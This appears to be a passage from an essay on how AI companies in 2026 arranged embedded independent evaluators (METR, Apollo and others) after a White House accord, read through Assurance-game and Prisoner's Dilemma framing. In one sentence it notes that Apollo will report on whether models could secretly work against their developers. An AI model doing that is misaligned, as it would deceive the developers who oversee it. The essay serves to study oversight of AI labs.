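In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that would let the world slow AI development later (Fortune, 2026). They didn't ask any company to slow down at the time. Such tools suit an Assurance game, where a developer would hold back if it could check that the others were doing the same.

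In September, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, whatever its rivals did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to do the same. At the end of the month, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that encourages them to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

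Embedded evaluators could make a research programme easier to organise by checking whether a developer had put a team on its half of a project. The refunds and bonds described above require this check. The evaluators' published findings are also a public good, since other developers can learn from them.

Anthropic's pledge looks like a visible first move in an Assurance game, and OpenAI's quick reply fits that reading. But a promise is easy to make, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma OpenAI would have had just as much reason to make one and then do less than it said. The companies' later actions are better evidence of which game they were in. A voluntary accord is ambiguous in the same way, because it can be enough when everyone prefers to cooperate as long as the others do, but it won't hold when each would rather break it.

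Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, which would be far more than either joint fund. But Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and they already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

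The next step, described in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, was much closer to the pledge. Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. A security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objected that six people can't audit a leading AI company and called the arrangement a pilot.

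OpenAI took longer, and while it was still finalising contracts, it fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. Whatever the reason for the firings, that fear would hinder evaluators, who depend on employees talking to them.

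On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports on whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

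In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators, but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. If thezvi is right, the accord may have made it easier for OpenAI to do less by giving it a looser promise to keep.
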